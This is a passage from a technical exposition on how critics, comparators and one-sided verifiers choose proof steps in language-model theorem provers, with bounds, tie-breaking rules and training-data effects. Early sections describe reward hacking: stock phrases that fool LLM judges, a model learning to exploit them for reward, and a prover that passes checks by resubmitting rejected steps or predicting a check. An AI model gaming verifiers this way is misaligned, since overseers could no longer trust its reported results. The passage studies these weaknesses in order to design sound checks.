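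The test errors also have to resemble the errors the prover will make. Han recommends measuring on the proposing model's own mistakes, and cites a 2025 experiment by Ken Tsui with 14 open models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, although they caught the same errors when these were presented as someone else's.

Language-model judges can be easy to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, reports that answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false-acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. A model in training can learn to exploit this weakness just by occasionally producing such an answer and receiving a reward for it.

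Search has a similar effect without any training, because a prover builds only on steps that passed. If the prover resubmits rejected steps, an unsound step's overall chance of passing can exceed the per-step bound, even when the bound holds for each check. With ν = 0.3, an unsound step checked ten separate times will pass at least once with probability up to 97%. The prover can avoid this by recording every rejection and never resubmitting that step at that state. This loses no sound steps, because a one-sided critic rejects only unsound ones.

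For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues would allow a language model as the checker only if its chance of passing a false claim has a bound that holds for every strategy the model defending the claim could use. The earlier paper *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) states the classical bound for repeated rounds, which has the same form as νᵐ, and explains that it does not carry over to ordinary language models. In the paper's experiments on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the answers the checking model accepted were no more accurate than the rest, or were less accurate, for some weak pairs of models.

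A mathematically proven bound can hold under this pressure. Freivalds' check misses a wrong matrix product at most half the time, even if a model has trained for years to produce wrong products that pass. But the checker must choose the random vector after the model has committed to its answer. If the model knew the check would use r = (1, 0), it could write anything in the second column of C and pass every time.

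## Building a comparator from the critic and breaking ties

The comparator that Sunkaraneni and colleagues derive from a one-sided critic works as follows for two candidates a and b at the same state:

1. Run the verifier on a and on b.
2. If it rejects exactly one of them, choose the other.
3. If it accepts both or rejects both, toss a fair coin.

In the P ∨ Q example, the critic that tries random truth values rejects the dead end `left` one time in four and never rejects `right`. The comparator therefore picks `right` without a coin flip a quarter of the time, and a coin flip selects it in half of the remaining cases, for an overall probability of 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8.

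### The guarantee and its proof

Corollary 1 in the paper by Sunkaraneni and colleagues states that a one-sided verifier gives a critic with edge β = 1 − ν and a comparator with edge σ = (1 − ν)/2. The value of β follows from the definition of ν. For σ, suppose a is sound and b is unsound, and let p be the probability that the verifier rejects b.

1. The verifier accepts a with probability 1, because a is sound. So it either rejects b alone or accepts both steps.
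2. It rejects b alone with probability p, and the comparator then chooses a.
3. It accepts both with probability 1 − p. The coin then picks a half the time, which adds (1 − p)/2.
4. The total probability of choosing a is p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + p/2.
5. This total grows with p, and p is at least 1 − ν. The comparator therefore chooses a with probability at least 1/2 + (1 − ν)/2 = 1 − ν/2.

The edge σ is thus at least (1 − ν)/2, and the chance of choosing the unsound step is at most ν/2. All of that error comes from the coin flip that breaks ties, because whenever the verifier separates a sound step from an unsound one, it ranks them correctly.

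Running the critic m times independently on each step replaces ν with νᵐ, so five runs per step at ν = 0.5 reduce the comparator's error to at most 1/64.

The checks on a and b need not be independent of each other. To see why, let A be 1 if the verifier accepts a and 0 if it rejects a, and define B in the same way for b. Given the two verdicts, the rule chooses a with probability

1/2 + (A − B)/2,

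which is 1, 1/2 or 0 as it should be. The average of A − B depends only on how often the verifier accepts each step, and not on how the two verdicts vary together. (The same formula gives an edge of (1 − γ − ν)/2 when the verifier also rejects sound steps with probability up to γ.) A critic can therefore save work by trying the same random truth values on both candidates.

The coin flip must be independent of which step is sound. A tie-break computed from the text of the two steps would be a fixed rule, and it might pick the unsound step every time.

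### Random and fixed tie-breaking

A programmer might replace the coin with a simpler rule such as "on a tie, take the first candidate". This rule always chooses the sound step if it comes first. If it comes second, the rule chooses it only when the verifier rejects the unsound step, so the guarantee falls to 1 − ν. The table gives the chance of choosing the sound step when the verifier accepts the unsound one with probability exactly ν.

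| ν | Fair coin | "Take the first", sound step first | "Take the first", unsound step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

In the worse order, the fixed rule beats chance only if ν is below 1/2. With ν = 0.9, it chooses the unsound step nine times in ten, and a majority vote over repeated comparisons would make that mistake more likely. Breaking ties with a coin flip beats chance for every ν below 1, so a majority vote can improve its accuracy.

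Breaking ties with a coin toss gives a success rate equal to the average of the two fixed-rule columns. Shuffling the two candidates and taking the first on a tie is therefore equivalent to tossing a coin, provided the system reshuffles for each comparison.

Breaking ties by a fixed order can beat a coin flip if the sound step usually comes first. Suppose that, among pairs with one sound and one unsound step, the sound step comes first with probability q, regardless of the verifier's verdicts. A comparator that picks the first step in a tie then succeeds on these pairs with probability 1 − (1 − q)ν. With ν = 0.5, that is 85% if q = 0.7 and 65% if q = 0.3, compared with 75% for the coin. So it makes sense to break ties with a model's own ranking only after checking that the ranking helps.

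In their experiments, Sunkaraneni and colleagues departed from their theory and broke ties in the final ranking by choosing the lowest-numbered proposal. They generated the proposals independently, so a proposal's number should not have predicted whether it was correct. On three of their four pools of software patches, the first proposal passed the hidden tests about as often as a randomly chosen one, with a gap of at most 2.2 percentage points. On the fourth pool, the first proposal passed 61.8% of the time and a random one 56.0%, so even an order that looks arbitrary is worth checking before using it to break ties.

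### What the comparator cannot tell apart

The guarantee applies only when exactly one of the two steps is sound. In many pairs from a real pool, both steps are sound or both are unsound, and users can't tell from the comparator's output which kind of pair it compared.

Suppose a pool contains three sound and five unsound steps, and the verifier accepts each unsound step independently with probability exactly ν = 0.3. Two sound steps always tie, because the verifier accepts both. A sound and an unsound step tie with probability ν. Two unsound steps tie if the verifier accepts both or rejects both, which has probability ν² + (1 − ν)².

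| Pair | Pairs in the pool | Chance of a tie | Expected ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sound steps | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| One sound, one unsound | 15 | 0.30 | 4.5 |
| Two unsound steps | 10 | 0.58 | 5.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | | 13.3 |

Nearly half the pairs tie, but in only 4.5 of them does the coin's result affect whether the chosen step is sound.

When a pair doesn't tie, the loser is certainly unsound, but the winner may be unsound too. Of the 14.7 decided pairs expected in this pool, 4.2 consist of two unsound steps, so about 29% of the winners are unsound.

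Breaking ties with a coin flip also loses information when the verifier rejects both steps, because the rule still returns one of them as the better choice. In this pool, about five of the thirteen ties are double rejections. A system that keeps the individual verdicts can discard both steps instead.

Once the rejected steps are discarded, all the remaining steps have the same verdict, so comparing them on those verdicts produces only ties. A comparator can improve on the critic's selection only if it has new evidence, such as a fresh run of a randomized verifier. If the verifier is deterministic, the derived comparator is no better than picking at random from the steps the critic accepted.

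### Ties at the top of a growing pool

A one-sided critic always produces a tie for the best verdict when the pool contains two or more sound steps. Larger pools are more likely to contain at least two, so these ties are more common in them.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that scores often tied when a language-model critic scored each proposed answer separately on GSM-Plus, a collection of 1,319 school-level word problems. With two answers per problem, the best score was tied on 56% of problems, and with eight, on 93%.

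Many of these ties were probably harmless, because several correct answers can share the top score. But some incorrect answers must have shared it too, because as the pool grew, choosing by critic score alone captured a smaller fraction of the gain that a perfect selector would have made from the extra answers. Choosing by pairwise comparison captured 77% to 80% of that gain for pools of two, four and eight.

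The pairwise judge in this experiment was a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that read both answers together, not the derived comparator. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, it declared a tie 18% of the time and chose correctly in 97% of the rest. If a tie counts as half a correct choice, its accuracy was 88%. As a critic, the same model accepted 96% of correct answers and 35% of incorrect ones. Applying the coin rule to those verdicts would give an accuracy of about 0.5 + (0.96 − 0.35)/2, or 80%.

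Reading both candidates together therefore helped here, but it doesn't always help. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the same calculation with the published rates gives about 70% for the coin rule and 68% for the judge that compared programs directly. These are averages over whole answers, so they don't guarantee anything about individual proof steps.

### Abstaining and half credit

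A comparator can also abstain when the verdicts match. Given one sound and one unsound step, it then chooses the sound one with probability at least 1 − ν and otherwise abstains, so it is never wrong. This is useful when the prover has a better option than guessing, such as exploring both steps or rerunning a randomized verifier. Reruns need a limit because two sound steps would tie every time.

Half credit gives each step half a point for a tie. This equals the average result of the coin without its randomness, which makes it convenient for measuring a comparator. Suppose a judge ties on a share τ of the pairs with one correct and one incorrect candidate, and is right on a share a of the others. With half credit, its accuracy is

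(1 − τ)a + τ/2 = 1/2 + (1 − τ)(a − 1/2),

and Sunkaraneni and colleagues use the last term as their estimate of the comparator edge. For the derived comparator, a = 1 and τ is at most ν, which gives back (1 − ν)/2 as the guaranteed edge.

Separating the tie rate τ from the accuracy a on decided pairs can show where an improvement came from. In one experiment, giving a patch comparator access to the code repository barely changed its tie rate, from 32% to 33%, but raised its accuracy on decided pairs from 56% to 63%.

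Half credit for ties can also change which candidate wins overall. In a pool of eight, suppose one step wins four comparisons and loses three, while another wins three and ties four. The first step leads 4 to 3 if only wins count, but the second leads 5 to 4 with half credit. Sunkaraneni and colleagues counted only wins. On pools of patches from Qwen models, they also tried several other ways of adding up the comparisons, including one designed to reduce ties. The results differed by at most one percentage point, so the quality of the judgments mattered more than how they were counted.

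Language-model judges can favour whichever candidate appears first, in effect applying a hidden fixed-order rule. The researchers therefore presented each pair in both orders and deliberately recorded a tie unless the judge chose the same candidate both times. On the software patches, the two answers agreed for 74% of pairs.

### Getting more from the same judge

Some ties occur because a judge's scores are too coarse. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave each attempt a whole-number score, and 26.7% of pairs tied. Averaging sixteen evaluations reduced the share to 5.5%.

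Kwok and colleagues then removed ties altogether. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could write, and an ordinary judge reports only the most probable one. They instead averaged all the scores, weighted by their probabilities, so two attempts that would both have received a 5 might get 4.6 and 4.7.

In one task, using a weighted average to break ties produced more correct choices but also some wrong ones. Two attempts had rewritten a slow database query, but only one included a check of the result against the original query on the real database. Over 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, the ordinary judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times, tied the two 88 times, and never preferred the wrong one. Breaking those ties with a coin flip would have made it right about 56 times. The weighted average on the same scale was right 69 times and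 wrong 31 times. On a twenty-point scale, it was right 77 times.

The ties therefore contained information that random tie-breaking would have ignored. The finer scores gave an answer every time but were less reliable than the ordinary judge, whose few decisions on this pair were all correct. They are a good option when the system must choose one candidate, but not when it treats each decision as proof that the loser is bad.

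### Asking a second judge

A mechanical verifier usually provides no finer signal than its verdict, so a system may send tied pairs to a different judge. Suppose that, given one sound and one unsound step that the verifier has accepted, this judge picks the sound one with probability t. The combined comparator then succeeds with probability at least 1 − ν(1 − t). With ν = 0.3, this bound is 85% for a coin flip, 91% for a judge with t = 0.7, and 82% for a misleading judge with t = 0.4. Even a judge that is always wrong can't lower the success probability below 1 − ν, or 70%, because the judge never overrules a rejection.

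The value of t has to come from tied pairs, because the unsound step in those pairs has already got past the verifier and may also be harder than usual for the second judge to spot.

Two systems from 2026 apply this idea while training models. Both start from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, an automatic check scores each attempt 1 or 0, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

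In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, with eight attempts per problem. When some attempts were correct and others were not, the check alone set the rewards. When all were correct or all were incorrect, which happened in roughly 45% of groups, a larger language model compared their reasoning in pairs, and a tie counted as half a win. In the version that uses fewer comparisons, the larger model compared each new attempt with at most three earlier ones (the best, the middle and the worst so far). A Bradley–Terry model, which gives each attempt a strength to best explain the wins and losses, then turned the results into rewards.

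The average score on six mathematics, science and programming benchmarks was 46.3 with the check alone and 53.9 with the economical version. The control experiments support asking the second judge only about ties. Comparing every pair within the tied groups gave 53.5, but ignoring the check and using the same kind of tournament for all groups gave 51.6. Scoring the tied attempts one at a time instead of in pairs gave 51.3.

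The main judge was DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters, so part of the gain may come from learning from a much stronger model's judgments. That is consistent with the earlier result that a useful critic needs information from outside the proposals.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Behavioral Self-Rewarding, a method in which the model being trained is also the judge. The model repairs software, then compares pairs of its own attempts that had the same test result. It judges with outside information, a reference patch that it doesn't see while repairing. For failed attempts, it looks for signs of progress, such as searching the right part of the code. The comparisons change rewards only slightly, so every passing attempt still gets a higher reward than every failing one. In the main version, they adjust only the rewards of failing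 attempts, by at most 0.15.

After 400 training steps, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 32.1% after training on test results alone. A 32-billion-parameter model trained for 270 steps solved 35.5%, compared with 34.4%, a gain smaller than the variation between evaluation runs.

Wu and colleagues also gave the 14-billion-parameter model random rewards of the same size as the judge's, the equivalent of tossing coins. After 270 steps it solved 30.9% of tasks, about the same as the 31.0% with test results alone and less than the 33.2% with the judge's rewards. The share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts fell from 45.0% to 42.8% with random rewards and rose to 46.6% with the judge's. Breaking ties at random is harmless when a system has to choose one of two steps anyway, but it can't replace an informed judgment when a model learns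 from the result.

### Turning comparisons into training data

Developers can also save a comparator's decisions as examples of which step to prefer. A common method for training on them is direct preference optimization (DPO). *CuDIP* (2025) applies DPO to theorem proving and describes each example as a prompt, a preferred response w and a less preferred response l. For a prover, the prompt is the proof state and the responses are two steps.

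Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. DPO computes the margin

M = c · [ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))],

where c is a positive constant, and reduces the loss ln(1 + e^(−M)). This makes w more probable relative to l than it was at the start.

Now suppose the two steps tied and a coin decided which to call w. On average, the loss is

½ ln(1 + e^(−M)) + ½ ln(1 + e^M),

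which is smallest at M = 0. A coin-flipped label says nothing about which step is better, but it still affects training, because it pulls the ratio between the two probabilities back to its starting value. Dropping the pair leaves the ratio free to change as the model learns from other examples.

The difference also matters for pairs with one sound and one unsound step. With ν = 0.3, if the verifier ties as often as its bound allows and a fresh coin toss breaks every tie, the labels on such pairs are correct 85% of the time. The ideal margin is then ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7. If developers drop the ties, all the remaining labels on such pairs are correct, and training keeps increasing the margin. Tossing the coin once and storing the result is riskier, since the model then trains on any wrong label again on every pass through the data.

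In experiments, too, ordinary DPO works better without ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, trained models on translation and summarization. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and paired the best with the worst. They then added an equal number of near-ties, each pairing the two versions with the closest scores. The added pairs kept the model nearer to its starting point and lowered the quality of its output. This happened even though the version with the slightly higher score was always labeled as preferred, rather than one chosen at random.

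Chen and colleagues also modified DPO to accept "tie" as a third label, which removed the loss of quality. For proof steps, a tie label would suit two sound candidates. It would be wrong when the verifier has missed an unsound step, because the model would learn to keep the original probability ratio between a good step and a bad one. There is also no way to label a pair to show that both steps are bad.

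### Preferences from proof assistants

Several recent provers learn from steps that Lean has rejected. *LeanPolish* (2026) mentions BFS-Prover, which used rejected tactics as the less preferred responses in DPO, and ImProver 2, which trains on better and worse rewrites of proofs. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) describes the simplest preference pairs, in which a tactic that Lean can apply is preferred to one that produces an error.

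The P ∨ Q example shows the weakness of these pairs. Lean rejects `exact hq` and accepts `right`, `left` and `have h2 := hq`. The four tactics form six pairs. `exact hq` loses three of them, but only one of the three winners, `right`, is sound. The other three pairs tie. Dropping ties would therefore remove the two comparisons that distinguish a sound step from a merely legal one, `right` against `left` and `right` against the useless copy `have h2 := hq`.

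Verdicts on legality can still help a model that often makes illegal moves. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* uses Lean's verdicts on individual tactics as rewards to train the prover STP-Lean. This improved the prover's score on the benchmark MiniF2F by 2.5 percentage points, with 64 attempts per problem, while rewarding only finished proofs improved it by 1.2 points.

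In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) go further and distinguish legal steps by what happened after them. They began with BFS-Prover-V2 and found that extra training on textbook proofs made it worse, because it learned to write tactics that Lean accepted but that didn't advance the proof. They therefore sorted the steps from the prover's searches into three levels, from lowest to highest: tactics that cause errors, legal tactics whose branches used up the search budget without producing a proof, and tactics that belong to a completed proof. For training, a step from the top level is preferred to alternatives from either lower level at the same state.

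One of their examples resembles `left`. For positive numbers uᵢ and vᵢ, the goal is to show that the sum of uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ is at least zero. A tempting tactic splits off the sum of the vᵢ, which is positive, but the rest can be negative. With a single term and u = v = 1, the rest equals −1, so the proof can't be completed. Lean accepts the split, and the only evidence against it is the failed search afterwards.

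These labels have a different weakness from the comparator's. The preferred step may have been a detour, since even `have h2 := hq` could appear in a finished proof, and the less preferred step may be sound, since a search can fail even when a proof exists. Li and colleagues accept this and deliberately favour steps that led to a proof within the budget. Their prover solved more than 55% of a new set of 400 optimization problems, but the training also included new proofs and a second change to DPO, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the three levels.

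## Choosing among many candidate steps over a whole proof

A prover usually has more than two candidate steps at a state, and it must choose well many times in a row. Sunkaraneni and colleagues combine the critic and the comparator into a procedure they call a committee and bound its chance of failure, first at one state and then over a whole proof. Their bound holds for any critic and comparator with the required edges. But when both come from the same one-sided verifier, the comparator adds very little beyond what the critic contributes.

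### One step of the committee

At each unfinished state, the committee works as follows:

1. The language model proposes k steps.
2. The critic checks each step m times and discards any step that it rejects at least once.
3. If no step survives, the committee reports failure.
4. Otherwise, the comparator votes r times on every pair of survivors, and the majority decides each pair. The prover takes the step that wins the most pairs.

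The number of votes r is odd, so a majority always exists. Choosing the candidate with the most pairwise wins is Copeland's rule, which Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, trace to a 1951 work by Copeland. With k = 8, m = 10 and r = 5, the critic runs 80 times. If all eight steps survive, comparing the 28 pairs takes 140 votes. Each vote by the derived comparator takes two verifier runs, so this stage can add up to 280 runs.

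### The chance of a wrong step

Suppose the critic has edge β and the comparator has edge σ. Theorem 2 in the paper by Sunkaraneni and colleagues states that the committee fails to take a sound step with probability at most

P(no sound step in the pool) + k²(1 − β)ᵐ e^(−2rσ²).

The first term depends only on the proposing model. If its proposals are independent and each is sound with probability at least α, this term is at most (1 − α)ᵏ. The second term covers mistakes in selection.

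To derive the second term, suppose the pool contains at least one sound step. The critic never rejects sound steps, so they all survive. Take one sound step a and one unsound step b. Step b survives all m runs with probability at most (1 − β)ᵐ.

If b survives, the comparator casts r independent votes on the pair. Step a's expected share of the votes is at least 1/2 + σ, so a can lose the majority only if its share falls at least σ below its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, this happens with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). Multiplying this bound by the probability that b survives gives an upper bound on the chance that b both survives and beats a.

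The union bound extends this to the whole pool, because the chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. There are fewer than k² pairs of one sound and one unsound step, which gives the factor k². If none of these bad events happens, every surviving sound step beats every surviving unsound one.

A Copeland winner, a step that wins the most pairwise comparisons, must then be sound. Suppose two sound and three unsound steps survive. Each sound step beats all three unsound ones, so it wins at least three comparisons. Each unsound step can beat only the other two unsound ones, so it wins at most two. The same argument works for any number of surviving steps if at least one is sound, however the comparator ranks two sound steps or two unsound ones.

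The proof requires independence only between repeated runs on the same step and between repeated votes on the same pair, not between different steps or pairs. The critic that tries random truth values could therefore test every step in the pool on the same values. The comparator still needs fresh runs, because the critic's stored verdicts would only produce ties.

### Adding up the errors over a proof

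Lemma 1 extends the guarantee to a whole proof. If the committee's probability of failing at each state it reaches is at most ε, whatever happened earlier, then its probability of failing to complete a proof of starting rank at most L is at most Lε. A prover that takes only sound steps finishes within L steps, so the committee fails overall only if it fails at one of them, and the union bound limits the probability of this to the sum of the per-step bounds. The steps need not be independent, so an early choice may make later ones harder within the limit ε.

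Take a verifier with ν = 0.5, which gives β = 0.5 and σ = 0.25. With k = 8, m = 10 and r = 5, the selection term is

64 × (1/1,024) × e^(−0.625) ≈ 0.033.

Over 20 steps this adds up to 0.67, which is nearly useless because it guarantees only a 33% chance of success. Multiplying the steps' success probabilities, which is also valid here, raises the guarantee to about 51%. Doubling the number of critic runs to m = 20 reduces the 20-step total from 0.67 to about 0.00065.

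Sunkaraneni and colleagues also give a simpler version of the bound, with e^(−βm) in place of (1 − β)ᵐ, and use it to work out how many runs a system needs. For this verifier, the simpler version is much weaker, giving 0.23 per step at m = 10 instead of 0.033.

The proposals can be a bigger problem than the selection. In the earlier example of eight proposals, each with a 20% chance of being sound, none is sound about 17% of the time, so even a perfect selector would finish a 20-step proof only 2.5% of the time without retries. To bring the total failure probability below 1%, the theorem requires 36 proposals per state and 22 critic runs on each, still with five votes per pair.

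More proposals help only if they don't all fail together. In a simple model from the same paper, the proposals all succeed or all fail together with probability ρ, and are independent otherwise. If ρ is 1% and each proposal has a 20% chance of success, every proposal fails at least 0.8% of the time, however many there are. Summed over 20 steps, the bound on the chance of failure can't fall below 0.16.

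Lemma 1 is also pessimistic because it treats every unsound step as fatal. In the P ∨ Q example, `left` is fatal for a prover that never backtracks, but the useless copy `have h2 := hq` wastes only one move. The paper's experiments, however, mostly test selection among finished answers, so they provide little evidence about how errors add up over a long proof.

### What the derived comparator adds

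Suppose we remove the comparator and let the prover take any step that survives the critic. If the pool contains a sound step, it contains at most k − 1 unsound ones, and each survives with probability at most νᵐ. The prover therefore errs with probability at most (k − 1)νᵐ. With the same verifier and pool of eight, this simpler bound is about five times tighter than the selection term in Theorem 2.

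| Bound on selection error | m = 10, one step | m = 10, 20 steps | m = 20, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2, with five votes per pair | 0.033 | 0.67 | 0.00065 |
| Critic alone | 0.0068 | 0.14 | 0.00013 |

The committee also chooses a survivor, so the tighter bound applies to it too, and the comparison does not mean that the comparator makes things worse. Theorem 2 is loose here partly because it counts pairs instead of unsound steps, and partly because Hoeffding's inequality is weak for five votes. If each vote is right 75% of the time, the inequality bounds the chance of losing the majority by 0.54, but the true chance is 0.10.

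With fresh runs, the derived comparator reduces the error because each vote tests the survivors again. But a majority vote discards much of that evidence. Suppose the verifier rejects b in two of five votes and accepts both steps in the other three, which are then decided by coin flips. The two rejections prove that b is unsound, but b still wins by three votes to two if all three flips favour it.

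With ν = 0.5 and five votes, the majority chooses the unsound step about 10% of the time. In roughly 85% of those errors, the verifier had rejected that step at least once. The rule "one rejection settles it" uses the same verifier runs but flips a coin only if the verifier rejects neither step in any run, so its error is (1/2)⁵ × 1/2, or about 1.6%. To bring the error below one in a thousand, this rule needs nine runs per step and the majority vote needs 33.

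By the formula in the previous section, the derived comparator's choice depends only on the difference between the verifier's acceptance rates for a and b. Repeated votes therefore add no new information, since they only estimate that difference, with added noise from the coin. The critic measures the rates directly, and for a one-sided verifier we only need to know whether a rate is below 1, which a single rejection proves.

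In the example with eight candidates, the bound in Theorem 2 becomes tighter than the critic-only bound only once each pair gets r = 19 votes. Collecting those votes requires at least 19 more verifier runs on each surviving candidate. Using those runs as additional critic runs instead would reduce the critic-only bound by a factor of more than 500,000.

With a deterministic verifier, even fresh runs add nothing, and the Copeland winner is a random survivor.

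A prover with a good randomized verifier could also work without a fixed pool, proposing one step at a time and taking the first that passes m runs. If each proposal is independently sound with probability 20%, this takes at most five proposals per state on average. With ν = 0.5 and m = 13, the chance of taking an unsound step over 20 steps is just under 1%. The prover needs a limit on the number of attempts, though, because at a state where the model never proposes a sound step, an unsound one will eventually pass.

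### Comparators with information of their own

A comparator is useful when it can detect something that the verifier can't. Lean always accepts `right`, `left` and `have h2 := hq`, so picking one of them at random finds the sound step a third of the time. Suppose a separate judge casts independent votes, each favouring `right` over a given alternative with probability 75%. With five votes per pair, `right` wins the majority vote against both alternatives with probability at least 79%. With 33 votes per pair, that probability is at least 99.8%.

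Real judges' votes are rarely independent. In Kohli's panel of nine models, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so more votes would add less than these figures suggest.

Recognizing steps that are legal but useless requires an estimate of how much work remains. In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict the number of steps left in a Lean proof, in effect an estimate of rank. Given the current state and earlier tactics, the model predicted correctly 75.8% of the time and was off by 3.15 steps on average. Using these predictions to guide a search improved results on Mathlib4, Lean's main mathematical library, by 3.8% over a baseline of 41.4%.

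An average error of three steps is still large when two candidates differ in rank by only one. The training data also came entirely from successful proofs, so it contained no dead ends like the state after `left`. The model may therefore be better at detecting slow progress than at detecting that a goal has become unprovable.

*IneqAgent* (2026), a system for proving inequalities, uses a language model to score progress directly, from 0 to 1. The model receives the proof before and after a step, together with Lean's result. It is instructed to give no credit for longer text or cosmetic edits, so `have h2 := hq` should get none.

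Comparing formal proofs is hard for many models. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) counts a comparison as correct only if the model prefers the better proof in both presentation orders. Gödel-Prover-SFT scored 36.4% when it graded proofs separately but 0.8% when it compared them in pairs, because it strongly favoured one position. RISE-Judge scored 18.9% grading separately and 32.0% comparing pairs, though guessing independently in each order would score 25%. The best model reached only 50% when spotting the flaw required following the proof state through several tactics.

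Comparison has a clearer advantage where separate scores are too coarse to distinguish candidates. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs of answers that a judge had scored equally although one was better. When the judge compared the two answers directly, it chose one in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the difference in quality was small and 94.1% when it was large.

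Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested both methods on the school-level word problems in GSM-Plus. Increasing the pool from two to eight answers raised final accuracy from 57.0% to 62.8% with the critic alone, and from 60.2% to 75.5% with pairwise comparison. A simple majority vote over eight answers reached 66.9%, better than the critic alone but worse than pairwise comparison.

Studies that select among whole proofs written in ordinary mathematical language don't agree on whether pairs are better:

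- In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), the model o4-mini chose among eight proofs more successfully in pairwise tournaments than by grading each proof separately.
- *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found the opposite for a strong grader with more context, which beat both all-pairs and knockout tournaments.
- *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) found no clear winner. The better method depended on the model and the dataset.

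The judge's information seems to matter more than whether it sees one proof or two. Guan and Du tested the two factors separately. Their method runs a knockout tournament in which several language-model judges compare each pair of answers, each on a different aspect, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. It gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. Results were worse when one general judge voted repeatedly with the same amount of compute, or when the specialised judges approved or rejected each answer separately. Both judging separate aspects and comparing answers side by side therefore helped.

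### Noisy comparisons

Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, assume that each comparison of two numbers is correct with some fixed probability above one half, and that repeated comparisons are independent. They show that finding the largest of N numbers with error probability at most Q takes on the order of N log(1/Q) comparisons, while sorting them all takes on the order of N log(N/Q). Finding the best candidate therefore takes fewer comparisons than ranking the whole pool.

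One of their methods is a knockout tournament. It compares each pair of candidates once in the first round, three times in the second, five times in the third and so on, so the candidates that survive longest get the most comparisons. Eight candidates need 15 comparisons, while the committee example needs up to 140 votes. Higher reliability requires proportionally more comparisons in every round.

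Proof steps don't have the strict order that this theory assumes, since two steps can both be sound. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analyse a knockout tournament that needs only the distinction between correct and incorrect candidates. In the notation used here, with r votes per match and no critic, their bound on the chance of failure is

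(1 − α)ᵏ + ⌈log₂ k⌉ e^(−2rσ²),

where ⌈log₂ k⌉ is the number of rounds. To see why, follow one correct candidate through the tournament. If it loses to another correct candidate, follow that one instead. Only a loss to an incorrect candidate matters, and there is at most one such chance per round. For a pool of eight, the factor is 3 instead of 64.

Even so, it is better to use a one-sided verifier directly than to turn it into a comparator. With ν = 0.5 and eight candidates, the knockout bound requires 65 votes per match to bring the selection error below one in a thousand, which takes 910 verifier runs with the derived comparator. The critic alone needs 13 runs per candidate, or 104 in total. General theories of noisy comparison must allow for errors in both directions, so they can't use the fact that every rejection is correct.

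All these results assume that repeating a comparison gives new evidence. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling*, study the case where it doesn't. An algorithm gets one answer per pair, which is correct with probability at least 1/2 plus a constant, and errors on different pairs are independent. Recovering the exact order of a long list of n items is then impossible, because there is only one noisy answer about which of two neighbouring items is larger. But with high probability, the order that agrees with the most comparisons puts every item within a constant times log n places of its true position. *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

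This is encouraging for choosing a proof step from a large pool. Suppose 50 sound and 50 unsound steps survive, and the judge always gives the same answer for a given pair. It picks the sound step in 75% of mixed pairs, and in other pairs each step is equally likely to win. A sound step then wins about 62 of its 99 comparisons on average and an unsound one about 37, with a standard deviation below 5. A sound step almost certainly comes first, even though each pair is compared only once. With only four of each, the averages are 4.5 and 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.2, so an unsound step will sometimes win.

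The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent across pairs. But the judge may prefer a persuasive but unsound step to every alternative, and comparing that step with more candidates won't expose the error. Chen, Pan and colleagues recognise this limit and offer a second method, which ranks candidates by their average win rate. This method can tolerate a judge that always gets certain pairs wrong, but it can still fail if an incorrect answer has an unusually high win rate.

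## Proof assistants as the verifier

Lean is close to an ideal verifier for finished proofs. In the middle of a proof, it checks only whether a step is legal, and a legal step can still be a dead end. How well it works as a one-sided critic depends on how often a step's legality fails to match its soundness, and on a few practical causes of wrong verdicts.

### How Lean checks a step

Lean represents a proof as a term, an expression whose type is the statement it proves. A tactic builds part of the term and leaves a hole for each goal that remains. In the P ∨ Q example, `right` builds `Or.inr ?g`, where `?g` marks a missing proof of Q. Then `exact hq` fills the hole to give the finished term `Or.inr hq`. Lean then passes this term to the kernel, which works out the term's type from a small set of rules and compares it with the theorem's statement.

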